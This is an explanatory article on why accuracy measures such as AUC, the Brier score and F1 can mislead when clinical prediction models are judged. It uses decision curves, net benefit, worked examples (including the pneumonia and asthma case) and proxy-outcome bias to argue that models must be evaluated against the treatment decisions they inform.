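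Because people disagree about the right threshold, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable ones. This plot, called a decision curve, also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one (always zero). Where a model falls below either line, it is worse than following that simple policy.

Differences in net benefit often look tiny. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) imagine a model for high-grade prostate cancer tested on 600 men. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.167, against 0.157 for a biopsy of every man. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by the odds at the threshold gives 0.09, so using the model is as good as sparing nine men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers.

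The 95% confidence interval for that difference just includes zero, but Vickers and colleagues argue that doctors should use the model anyway. A doctor has to decide now whether to do a biopsy, and the option with the higher expected benefit is the better choice whatever its p-value. At a threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 men would probably not show a significant difference. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) nevertheless recommends showing the uncertainty. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Vickers and colleagues also want more data when the interval includes substantial harm.

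### When ROC curves cross

The same reversal can happen with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows a model's sensitivity and the proportion of healthy patients it wrongly flags at every possible cut-off on its score. AUC summarises the whole curve, but a hospital uses only one point or a short stretch of it.

The stakes set the treatment threshold (pt), which determines what part of the ROC curve matters. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes net benefit in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so flagging one more percentage point of the healthy patients is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by at least (1 − prevalence)/prevalence × pt/(1 − pt) points. If 20% of patients have the disease, this is 0.2 points at a 5% threshold and 2.7 points at a 40% threshold. At the lower threshold, many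 false alarms are acceptable, so the model needs to perform well at high sensitivity. If two models' ROC curves cross, the model with the larger area under its curve can be worse in the range the hospital needs.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives several calculated examples for a disease with a prevalence of 20%. The disease is meant to represent a cancer that is fatal if missed and fairly easy to treat if found, so a low threshold is appropriate. In the table, the specific test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the sensitive test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%.

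| | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Specific test | 0.725 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.725 | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Same model, overestimating risk | 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
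| Same model, underestimating risk | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

The well-calibrated model has a higher AUC than the sensitive test but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds. To find 95% of the cases, the model would have to flag about 75% of the healthy patients, while the test flags 50%. The model is more useful than the test at high thresholds. Above a threshold of about 32%, using the test is worse than treating no one, because half the healthy patients test positive and doctors cannot make the test stricter.

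The Brier score ranks the specific test, which misses half the cancers, above the sensitive one. It also ranks the model that underestimates risk above the one that overestimates it, which is the wrong order for a disease that is dangerous to miss. Assel and colleagues conclude that the preferable option always had the higher net benefit. That conclusion is close to circular, since they used the same judgement about harms to decide which option was preferable, and they acknowledge that net benefit incorporates clinical judgement. Their examples do show that the Brier score can rank models contrary to a doctor's stated priorities.

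The Brier score is an average over all treatment thresholds, most of which are irrelevant to any one decision. A patient's squared error equals twice the average, over all thresholds pt from 0 to 100%, of a penalty that is pt for a false alarm and 1 − pt for a missed case. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging over only the relevant range, and finds that this version ranks Assel and colleagues' examples much as net benefit at 5% does. The problem therefore lies more in including thresholds that nobody would use than in squared error itself.

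### When a miscalibrated model is worse than no model

In the table, the model that underestimates risk has an AUC of 0.75, while treating everyone has an AUC of 0.5. Yet at thresholds of 5% and 10%, patients would do better if doctors ignored the model and treated everyone.

According to Hoessly, a model is better than treating no one if, among patients at or above the threshold, the proportion who have the outcome is higher than the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if, among patients below the threshold, that proportion is lower than the threshold. Underestimating risk tends to violate the second condition by leaving high-risk patients below the threshold, and overestimating risk tends to violate the first.

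Suppose doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, and a model correctly sorts 1,000 patients into 100 with a 40% risk, 300 with a 12% risk and 600 with a 4% risk. Doctors treat the first 100, of whom 40 have the disease, and net benefit is 0.040 − 0.060/4 = 0.025. If the model instead overestimates risk by doubling every estimate, the 300 patients at 12% appear to be at 24%, so doctors treat 400 people. Of these, 76 (19%) have the disease, which is just under the threshold, and net benefit falls to 0.076 − 0.324/4 = −0.005. The AUC is 0.75 in both cases. A cruder model that correctly identified 200 patients with a 25% risk and put the rest at 6.25% would have a lower AUC, 0.67, but a net benefit of 0.0125.

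Both kinds of failure occur with real patients. Hoessly fitted a model using only age and blood pressure to data from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. At thresholds between about 10% and 23%, using the model was worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of two models for deciding which men with a raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level need a biopsy. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would accept that much risk of cancer before having a biopsy, so the choice between the models was largely irrelevant.

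A model can beat both simple policies and still be poorly calibrated, however. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, points out that such a model can do much less good than it would after recalibration.

### Which measures experts recommend

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., 2025) assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities is expected to score better than the correct one. It should also either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the proportion of positive results that are correct, meets neither. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models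 inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives a cancer example in which the F1 score favoured the more specific test even though missing a cancer could be fatal.

The share of patients classified correctly can favor a worse model at any threshold other than 50%, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Recalibrating ADNEX, for example, lowered this share from 79% to 69%. The recalibrated model found about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms. If finding one cancer is worth nine false alarms, these changes almost cancel out, and net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. Someone who looked only at the share classified correctly would have rejected a correction that did no harm.

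The guidance recommends reporting AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks among patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve. AUC and calibration are included because they help developers see what is wrong with a model, but according to the guidance, there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

### Can more information make decisions worse?

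I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected outcome of a rational decision-maker. This is a serious argument that a better model can never hurt. Suppose 1,000 patients each have an 8% risk and the threshold is 10%, so doctors treat no one. A free test then shows that half of them have a 2% risk and half a 14% risk. Doctors treat the second half, for a net benefit of 0.070 − 0.430/9 = 0.022. If the test had shown risks of 7% and 9%, nobody's treatment would have changed and the gain would have been zero. The gain cannot be negative, because doctors can always do what they would have done without the test, and they have a reason to do something else only when the new risk makes it the better choice.

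Good compared having a piece of information with not having it, but choosing between two models means comparing two pieces of information. The American statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about this comparison in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the stakes, if and only if someone with only the first could reproduce the second by relabelling the first or adding random noise to it. A precise blood pressure reading is at least as useful as a label of "high" or "normal", since anyone with the reading can work out the label. If neither signal can be reproduced from the other, each is better for some decisions.

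These results are correct, but they guarantee that a new model is at least as good as an old one only under three conditions.

**The new signal must contain the old one.** Models R and S below each sort 1,000 patients, 100 of them cases, into two groups. Both are perfectly calibrated.

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 400 patients, 90 cases (22.5%) | 65 patients, 60 cases (92%) |
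| Lower-risk group | 600 patients, 10 cases (1.7%) | 935 patients, 40 cases (4.3%) |
| Classified correctly | 68% | 95.5% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.074 | 0.060 |

S is better on every measure of accuracy but worse for patients if the threshold is 5%. It identifies 60 obvious cases but leaves 40 untreated, while R leaves 10. Neither model's output can be used to reproduce the other's. For a yes-or-no outcome, Blackwell's condition means that one ROC curve is never below the other, and these two curves cross. Neither a higher AUC nor a better Brier score rules out a crossing. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the true probabilities have the best expected Brier score, but this does not determine which of two imperfect models is better for a particular decision.

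Good's result applies to a doctor who sees both scores and combines them correctly. But hospitals usually replace the old model with the new one, and so lose any information that only the old score provided. Giving the new model more inputs does not solve this. The model still reduces those inputs to a single number, and fitting that number to the average patient can lose information about a small group, as happened with the young women in Suriyakumar and colleagues' example.

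**The probabilities must be correct for the decision at hand.** The doctor in Good's argument knows that a patient given a 14% risk really has a 14% risk. A doctor who takes an inflated estimate at face value can do worse than one with no estimate, as in the example with doubled risks. An accurate probability can also be the wrong one for the decision, for example when it is the patient's risk under current care and the doctor needs the risk without treatment.

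Dominitz and Manski prove that if a model gives the correct risk for every type of patient and doctors use the right threshold for each type, doctors make the best decision for everyone, whatever the stakes. Researchers could then publish the risks and leave the thresholds to doctors. Dominitz and Manski consider this realistic only where there are enough data to estimate risks without strong assumptions about their pattern. With an incorrect model, estimating risks and choosing thresholds are no longer separate tasks, because the best threshold may depend on the model's errors. For the model that doubles every risk, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% would fully correct the error.

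**The threshold must match the stakes.** Even correct risk estimates can lead to bad decisions if the same threshold is used for patients with different stakes. Dominitz and Manski consider a population split equally between two types of patient. Suppose the right threshold is 20% for the first type and 80% for the second, but the guideline sets 50% for all. A patient of the first type with a 45% risk then goes without a treatment that would help, and one of the second type with a 55% risk receives a treatment that does more harm than good.

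The damage can be measured by maximum regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible decision across all possible patient risks. On a scale where an untreated case of the disease counts as a loss of 1, maximum regret is 0.3 with the correct model and the 50% threshold. It is 0.2 without any model, if everyone of the first type is treated and no one of the second. These figures are worst cases, but using the model is also worse on average if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average loss of 0.045 compared with 0.02 without it. Real risks are seldom spread that way, so the example proves only that harm is possible. A milder mismatch can arise when a new model gives lower risks than its predecessor and the guideline keeps the old threshold. This is a difficulty with the American heart-risk equations of 2023.

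### Net benefit within groups

Net benefit can also be calculated separately for each group of patients, but comparing the results is awkward. Treating no one scores zero in every group, even though it does more damage where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add each group's starting position:

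**subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ · (ordinary net benefit in the group).**

The weight λ is the proportion of the outcome's harm that treatment prevents. A group with no disease scores 1, and one in which everyone has the disease and nobody is treated scores 0.

They tried the measure on a model for deciding who should join a diet and exercise programme to prevent type 2 diabetes. The data came from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database. They set the threshold at a five-year risk of 15%, and set λ at 0.58 because a trial of such a programme had found a 58% reduction in diabetes. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity.

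| Ethnic group | Share of people | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94.3% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 1.8% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 1.6% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 2.1% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and reduced the group's gain by 32 points, more than half of the total. Because this group makes up about 2% of the population, the loss would lower the overall figure by less than one point per 10,000. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between the Asian and white groups, but only by harming both.

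The second example was a model for choosing who should be scanned for lung cancer, with a threshold of 1.5% over six years and λ at 0.20. The choice of model made no meaningful difference. All three versions helped people at every level of deprivation, and the most deprived fifth gained the most, about 5 points per 10,000. Leaving a group characteristic out of a model does not always hurt the group, and the measure can show when it does.

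The overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. So if there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold, using the best model for each group also gives the best overall result.

The formula allows a different λ for each group, but in both examples the researchers used a single value for everyone. Ordinary net benefit likewise treats every true positive as an equal gain, which can hide the harm a doctor would want to find. In the hospital with groups A and B, the new model found 173 cases with 84 false alarms, and the old one found 162 cases with 156 false alarms. The new model therefore has the higher net benefit at every threshold, even though it saves about 7.5 fewer lives. Calculating net benefit within group B would reveal the loss, but to weigh it against the gain in group A, the hospital also has to know how much more the patients in B benefit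 from treatment. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* notes that when people gain different amounts from correct predictions, maximising accuracy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. Estimating those gains requires evidence about the effects of treatment, which a risk model alone does not provide.

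## Models that learn the effects of past care

Medical records show what happened to patients under the care they received. A model that fits those records closely predicts a low risk for patients whom treatment protected, even if their risk would be high without it. If doctors take the low prediction to mean that these patients don't need the treatment, a more accurate model can do more harm than a less accurate one.

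Suppose a hospital has always admitted everyone with pneumonia and put those who also have asthma in intensive care. It now wants to send home patients whose risk of death is below 2%. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 patients who are alike apart from asthma.

| | 900 patients without asthma | 100 patients with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths under the hospital's usual care | 36 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
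| Deaths if all of them stayed at home | 54 (6%) | 15 (15%) |
| Risk according to model 1, which ignores asthma | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Risk according to model 2, which includes asthma | 4% | 1% |

Model 2 has a higher AUC than model 1 (0.54 against 0.50) and a slightly better Brier score, and its estimates match the death rate in each group. However, everyone stays in hospital under model 1 and 37 patients die, whereas the patients with asthma go home under model 2 and the expected number of deaths rises to 51. A validation study done while the hospital still admitted patients with asthma would not reveal this danger, because about 1% of them would die, as the model predicted.

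### Risk under current care

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call what such a model estimates the risk "under current care". This is a patient's risk if treatment goes on as it did in the data from which the model learned. For patients of type x, let r0(x) be the risk without a treatment and r1(x) the risk with it. As before, p0(x) is the chance that such a patient gets the treatment now. If treated and untreated patients of the same type are otherwise similar, then

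**risk under current care = p0(x) · r1(x) + (1 − p0(x)) · r0(x).**

The treatment effect t(x), counted here in bad outcomes avoided, is r0(x) − r1(x). It follows that

**r0(x) − risk under current care = p0(x) · t(x).**

In the example, every patient with asthma got hospital care that lowered the risk of death by 14 percentage points, so model 2 understates their risk at home by 14 points. It understates the other patients' risk by only 2 points. The gap is widest for patients who nearly always get a treatment that helps them greatly, and they also lose the most if doctors withdraw it. More data would not narrow the gap, because model 2 already gives the correct risk under current care.

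The opposite mistake can hurt patients who seldom get a treatment that would help them. Suppose 90% of a group of frail patients die without an operation and 50% die with it, but surgeons operate on only one in ten. An accurate model then puts the group's risk of death at 86%. If surgeons take this to be the risk with an operation, they may stop operating on such patients, and the death rate would rise to 90%. The prediction would be self-fulfilling, because acting on it helps cause the predicted deaths and so keeps it accurate.

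Van Geloven and colleagues say a doctor and patient would ideally know both the risk with treatment and the risk without it. Sometimes one of the two is enough. If the risk without treatment is very low, treatment may be unnecessary, and if the outlook is poor even with treatment, the doctor and patient may decide against it. The risk under current care usually lies somewhere between the two, and records alone are seldom enough to tell where.

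### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

The asthma example simplifies a real case. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and other institutions tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Most of these patients would be more comfortable there, and hospital care cost roughly 20 times as much.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% had died. The researchers fitted eight models, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of if-then rules, to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The main test was how many patients died among those each model rated most likely to survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients the models rated safest,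 fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The team building the rules found that overall accuracy was a poor guide even before anyone considered the effects of past care. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues first weighted missed deaths and false alarms equally. The resulting rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but they rated almost everyone as low risk, and 9.8% of the patients rated as low risk died. When the researchers counted a missed death as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the rules classified only 45% of patients correctly, but just 15 of the 1,521 patients they rated as low risk died. That is 1%, the level the project's doctors considered acceptable.

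Accounts of the case often include an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures appear in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which made the case widely known. They seem to come from a second, smaller dataset, described in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The dataset covered 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure.

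| Data and outcome | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset, dire outcomes, 1,601 training patients | 0.774 | 0.863 |
| Second dataset, dire outcomes, 1,200 training patients | 0.828 | 0.866 |
| 14,199 hospital patients, death | 0.843 | About 0.02 higher |

The familiar figures exaggerate the neural network's advantage over logistic regression. Logistic regression did worse with 1,601 training patients than with 1,200, and the 2005 study suggests that the regression's method of selecting variables may have been responsible. The neural network was still more accurate, but the project probably gave up an advantage closer to 0.02 to 0.04 by not using it.

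According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule-learning program produced a rule from one of the datasets that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder, which would lower their death rate in records that covered only hospital patients. Either way, the low death rate did not show that these patients would be safe at home, and Caruana and colleagues consider their risk much higher than average without hospital care.

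In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues wrote that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could have tested this directly, but they considered it unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home. They instead proposed a trial that would randomise doctors to have access to a model or not.

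The second dataset included patients treated at home, but this did not fully solve the problem. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated what would have happened if doctors had used the neural network to decide where to treat 686 test patients. They would have sent home 394, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. They actually sent home 280, of whom five (1.8%) had one. The researchers estimated that the drop in admissions could save American emergency departments about $1.5 billion a year, though they called the analysis preliminary.

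This calculation assumes that the 132 patients whom doctors treated in hospital, but whom the network would have sent home, would all have done just as well at home. Three more dire outcomes among them would have raised the network's rate to 2.0%, above the doctors' rate. The published counts imply that three of these 132 patients had a dire outcome even in hospital, compared with two of the 262 whom both the network and the doctors would have sent home. These numbers are very small, but they are what one would expect if doctors had recognised some danger that the network missed.

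The project's researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but its weight for asthma was a single visible number, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive. Caruana and colleagues say that the team could have corrected the asthma problem in the neural network too, for instance by retraining it without patients who had asthma. But nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the network contained. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women more intensively, the network might have learned that they were at low risk.

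The team foresaw this harm but never used the neural network to send patients home, so nobody knows how many people with asthma it would have endangered. Not every such model does harm. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of model that adds up a separate risk curve for each characteristic and for some pairs of characteristics, so a doctor can inspect and edit every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression, so here the researchers could inspect the model without giving up accuracy. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had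 also received earlier or more intensive care.

Medical knowledge may be enough to show that an effect in a model has the wrong sign, but estimating the effect's true size takes evidence about similar patients who did not get the treatment. In the example at the start, deleting asthma from model 2 would raise asthma patients' estimated risk from 1% to 3.7%, still far below their 15% risk at home.

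### Three ways to mishandle treatment

Developers might try to avoid the problem by including treatment as a predictor, training the model only on untreated patients, or ignoring treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that each approach has a "causal blind spot" that can lead doctors to misinterpret the predicted risks.

The PREDICT model, fitted to data on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, partly from whether they take blood-pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes these drugs, van Geloven and colleagues obtained a risk of 15%. When they changed only the drug input to "no", the estimated risk fell to 11%. Someone who used these estimates to decide on treatment might conclude that she should stop taking the drugs.

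A more likely explanation is that people who take the drugs differ from those who don't in ways the model leaves out, such as an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure. An invented example shows how a helpful drug could produce these figures.

| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Share of drug users | Share of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure | 20% | 16% | 90% | 10% |
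| No earlier diagnosis | 10% | 8% | 10% | 90% |

The drug lowers everyone's risk by a fifth, but the average risk is 15.2% among users and 11% among non-users because most users already had the more dangerous condition. This is confounding, in which a factor missing from the model affects both who gets the treatment and who has the outcome. If the woman has an earlier diagnosis, stopping the drug would raise her risk from 16% to 20%.

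The way patients are selected for the data can also make a modifiable risk factor look harmless or even protective. Some models for patients with heart conditions predict a lower risk of death for those who are obese. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that patients who developed a heart condition without being obese are more likely to have another, more dangerous cause, perhaps a genetic one. Gaining weight would not remove that cause. The pattern may arise only because the data exclude everyone without a heart condition.

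The other problem arises when a model includes a consequence of the treatment or habit being studied. A British study of more than 17 million adults found a lower risk of death from COVID-19 in smokers than in non-smokers after adjusting for other factors, including respiratory disease. Because smoking causes respiratory disease, this adjustment could hide part of the harm from smoking. The paper warned against interpreting the result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result nearly led France to exclude smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

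If the New Zealand researchers had built the model using only people who were not taking blood-pressure drugs, it would still have estimated the woman's risk at about 11%. That figure describes the relatively healthy people whose doctors saw no need for the drugs, and she may not be like them.

Excluding people who start the drug later makes the problem worse. Someone who has a heart attack in the first month has had little time to start the drug, so they stay in the data, while many who remain well for years start it and are excluded. The remaining group therefore has too many early heart attacks. Epidemiologists call this kind of error immortal time bias.

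Restricting the data to treated patients is common even when the aim is to decide whom to treat. One review covered 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to inform decisions about starting it. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, is also based only on patients who had surgery. Its estimates may not apply to people whom surgeons would have turned down for reasons not included in the model.

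A model that leaves out treatment estimates the risk under current care, as in the pneumonia case. QRISK3, the English heart-risk model, leaves out treatment that begins after the prediction. Some people in its data began taking a statin in the years that followed, so a person's predicted risk may be low partly because similar people went on to receive statins. The doctor, however, wants to know the risk without a statin.

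A high predicted risk under current care is also hard to interpret. It may suggest that a patient needs more treatment, but it does not show how much more treatment would help, or even what treatment similar patients received. Once doctors act on the predictions, the care they give may differ from the care recorded in the data, so the predictions may stop being correct.

Van Geloven and colleagues point out that more flexible models and larger datasets do not correct any of these errors. They recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates the risk a patient would have with or without a specified treatment.

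### Predicting the cost of care instead of illness

Past care can affect the outcome a model predicts, as well as a patient's risk of that outcome. Some American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex medical needs and use commercial algorithms to choose who receives it. Many of these algorithms predict a patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

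The main cause was unequal access to care. One patient may receive $10,000 of treatment while an equally ill patient who has more trouble seeing a doctor receives only $7,000 worth. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second needs at least as much help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

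Cost is a proxy here, a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. An ordinary validation study compares predicted costs with actual costs, so it can't show that the ranking by need is wrong. Improving the cost predictions may even make the ranking worse.

### When more inputs make a proxy model worse

Developers often give a model all the information they have, assuming that useless inputs will do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows why this can fail when the model predicts a proxy for the outcome of interest. Its main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but the same reasoning applies to health care.

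Take 200 patients with the same recorded diagnoses, half of whom have easy access to care. The numbers are again invented.

| | 100 patients with easy access | 100 patients with poor access |
|---|---|---|
| High costs next year | 40 | 20 |
| High medical need next year | 20 | 30 |
| Predicted chance of high costs, simple model | 30% | 30% |
| Predicted chance of high costs, full model with access | 40% | 20% |

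Patients with easy access to care cost more because they use more of it. They are also healthier than others with the same diagnoses, since people who see doctors often are less likely to have undetected illnesses.

Adding access to the model improves its Brier score for high costs from 0.21 to 0.20. But if the same predictions are used as estimates of high need, the score worsens from 0.19 to 0.21. Suppose a programme has 100 places. If it uses the full model, all the places go to patients with easy access, 20 of whom have high need. The simple model can't distinguish between the groups, so the programme would have to choose patients at random and would reach about 25 with high need.

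Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' criterion is to leave out an input if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They prove that leaving it out then reduces the average squared error for the true outcome, provided that the model's prediction is linear in that input. The proof uses a simple identity:

**increase in squared error for the true outcome = V − 2C.**

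V, which can't be negative, is the additional variation in the proxy that the input explains. C is the covariance between the full model's predictions and the true outcome among patients with the same values for the other inputs. When the full model ranks these patients in the wrong order, C is negative and the error must rise. In the example, V is 0.01 and C is −0.005, so the squared error rises by 0.02, which matches the difference in Brier scores.

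The identity also implies that an input with a positive C increases the error if C is less than half of V. Suppose 26 patients with easy access and 24 with poor access had high need. Adding access would worsen the Brier score for need from 0.190 to 0.198, because the model would greatly exaggerate the small difference between the groups. But the programme would reach 26 high-need patients instead of about 25. In these examples, the number of high-need patients the programme reaches depends on whether the input ranks the two groups in the right order.

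The same criterion explains the asthma problem. For a decision about sending patients home, death under hospital care is a proxy for death at home. Asthma was associated with a lower risk of death under hospital care but would probably have raised the risk of death at home, so a model fitted only to hospital deaths should leave it out. In the example at the start, including asthma improves the Brier score for hospital deaths but worsens it for deaths at home, from 0.0653 to 0.0658. A model fitted to deaths at home should include asthma, because it would then be associated with a higher risk.

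Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their broader argument on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, a synthetic version of the original patient records, created to protect privacy. They fitted two models to predict future medical costs. The full model used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic characteristics such as race. The simple model used only the 128 inputs that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

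The result is good evidence that extra inputs can make a proxy model worse at finding patients in need. But it does not directly test the criterion, because the researchers removed 22 inputs together and some of them may have been useful. The measure of need is also imperfect. Patients with poor access to care may have chronic diseases that no doctor has diagnosed, so the measure could miss some of the need among the same patients the cost model overlooks.

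Dropping inputs can also be a mistake. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally helps if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error. To apply the criterion, developers have to know or assume how an input relates to an outcome they usually haven't recorded. The researchers suggest measuring the true outcome directly, at least in a sample of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by predicting a more direct measure of illness instead of cost. But even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients would benefit most from the extra help.

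## Why predicting a bad outcome differs from predicting who benefits

A model can predict a patient's risk accurately but give little information about how much treatment would help. The benefit of a treatment is r0(x) − r1(x), the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. A patient who has a 90% chance of dying with or without an operation gains nothing from it, while a patient whose risk it lowers from 20% to 10% gains 10 percentage points. A surgeon who knew only that the two patients' risks without the operation were 90% and 20% could not tell which one to operate on.

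Doctors use predicted risks to choose whom to treat. They give cheap, fairly safe treatments, like statins, to the patients with the worst outlook, but may reserve scarce or harsh ones for those with the best outlook, because treating the others seems futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. Either rule works only if the benefit of treatment rises or falls with risk as doctors assume.

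### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people because of the side effects, so it decides to keep the therapy for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and the hospital stops giving these patients radiotherapy.

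However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy does not prolong life for patients with slow-growing tumours. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who benefit and keeps treating those who don't. Patients with fast-growing tumours die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions appear correct.

An earlier commentary by van Amsterdam and colleagues applies the usual checks to a similar model, for stage IV lung cancer. As with the pneumonia model, it would prove accurate in a validation study if doctors still treated everyone. It would also look accurate if doctors used it during the study, because the patients with a poor predicted outlook would do worse than before. The model could also meet every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for prediction models.

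The example is hypothetical, and its claim about how tumours respond is based on a 1966 study. The only outcome it includes is survival, whereas doctors usually give palliative radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. The mechanism is still plausible, since rapid growth can make a cancer both more dangerous and more vulnerable to treatment.

### A new predictor that raises accuracy and lowers survival

A made-up example shows how large the harm can be. A hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its old model predicts 12% for all 1,000 patients with a certain disease, so all of them are treated, and 12% survive. A new model adds a test result that splits the patients into two halves, one with a 16% chance of survival and the other with 8%. Both figures are correct for patients who get the treatment. Without it, survival would be 15% in the 16% half and 2% in the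 8% half.

| Survivors | Good outlook (500 patients) | Poor outlook (500 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If doctors treat everyone | 80 | 40 | 120 (12%) |
| If doctors treat no one | 75 | 10 | 85 (8.5%) |
| Extra survivors because of treatment | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| With the new model, which treats only the good-outlook half | 80 | 10 | 90 (9%) |
| If doctors treat only the poor-outlook half | 75 | 40 | 115 (11.5%) |

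Since 8% is below the threshold, the hospital stops treating the poor-outlook half, and 30 more patients die. If it had to halve the number of treatments, it could have treated only the poor-outlook half, and five more patients would have died instead of 30. Side effects cannot justify the new policy if they are equally bad in both halves. If a 6-point gain in survival is too small to outweigh them, so is a 1-point gain, and the hospital should treat no one.

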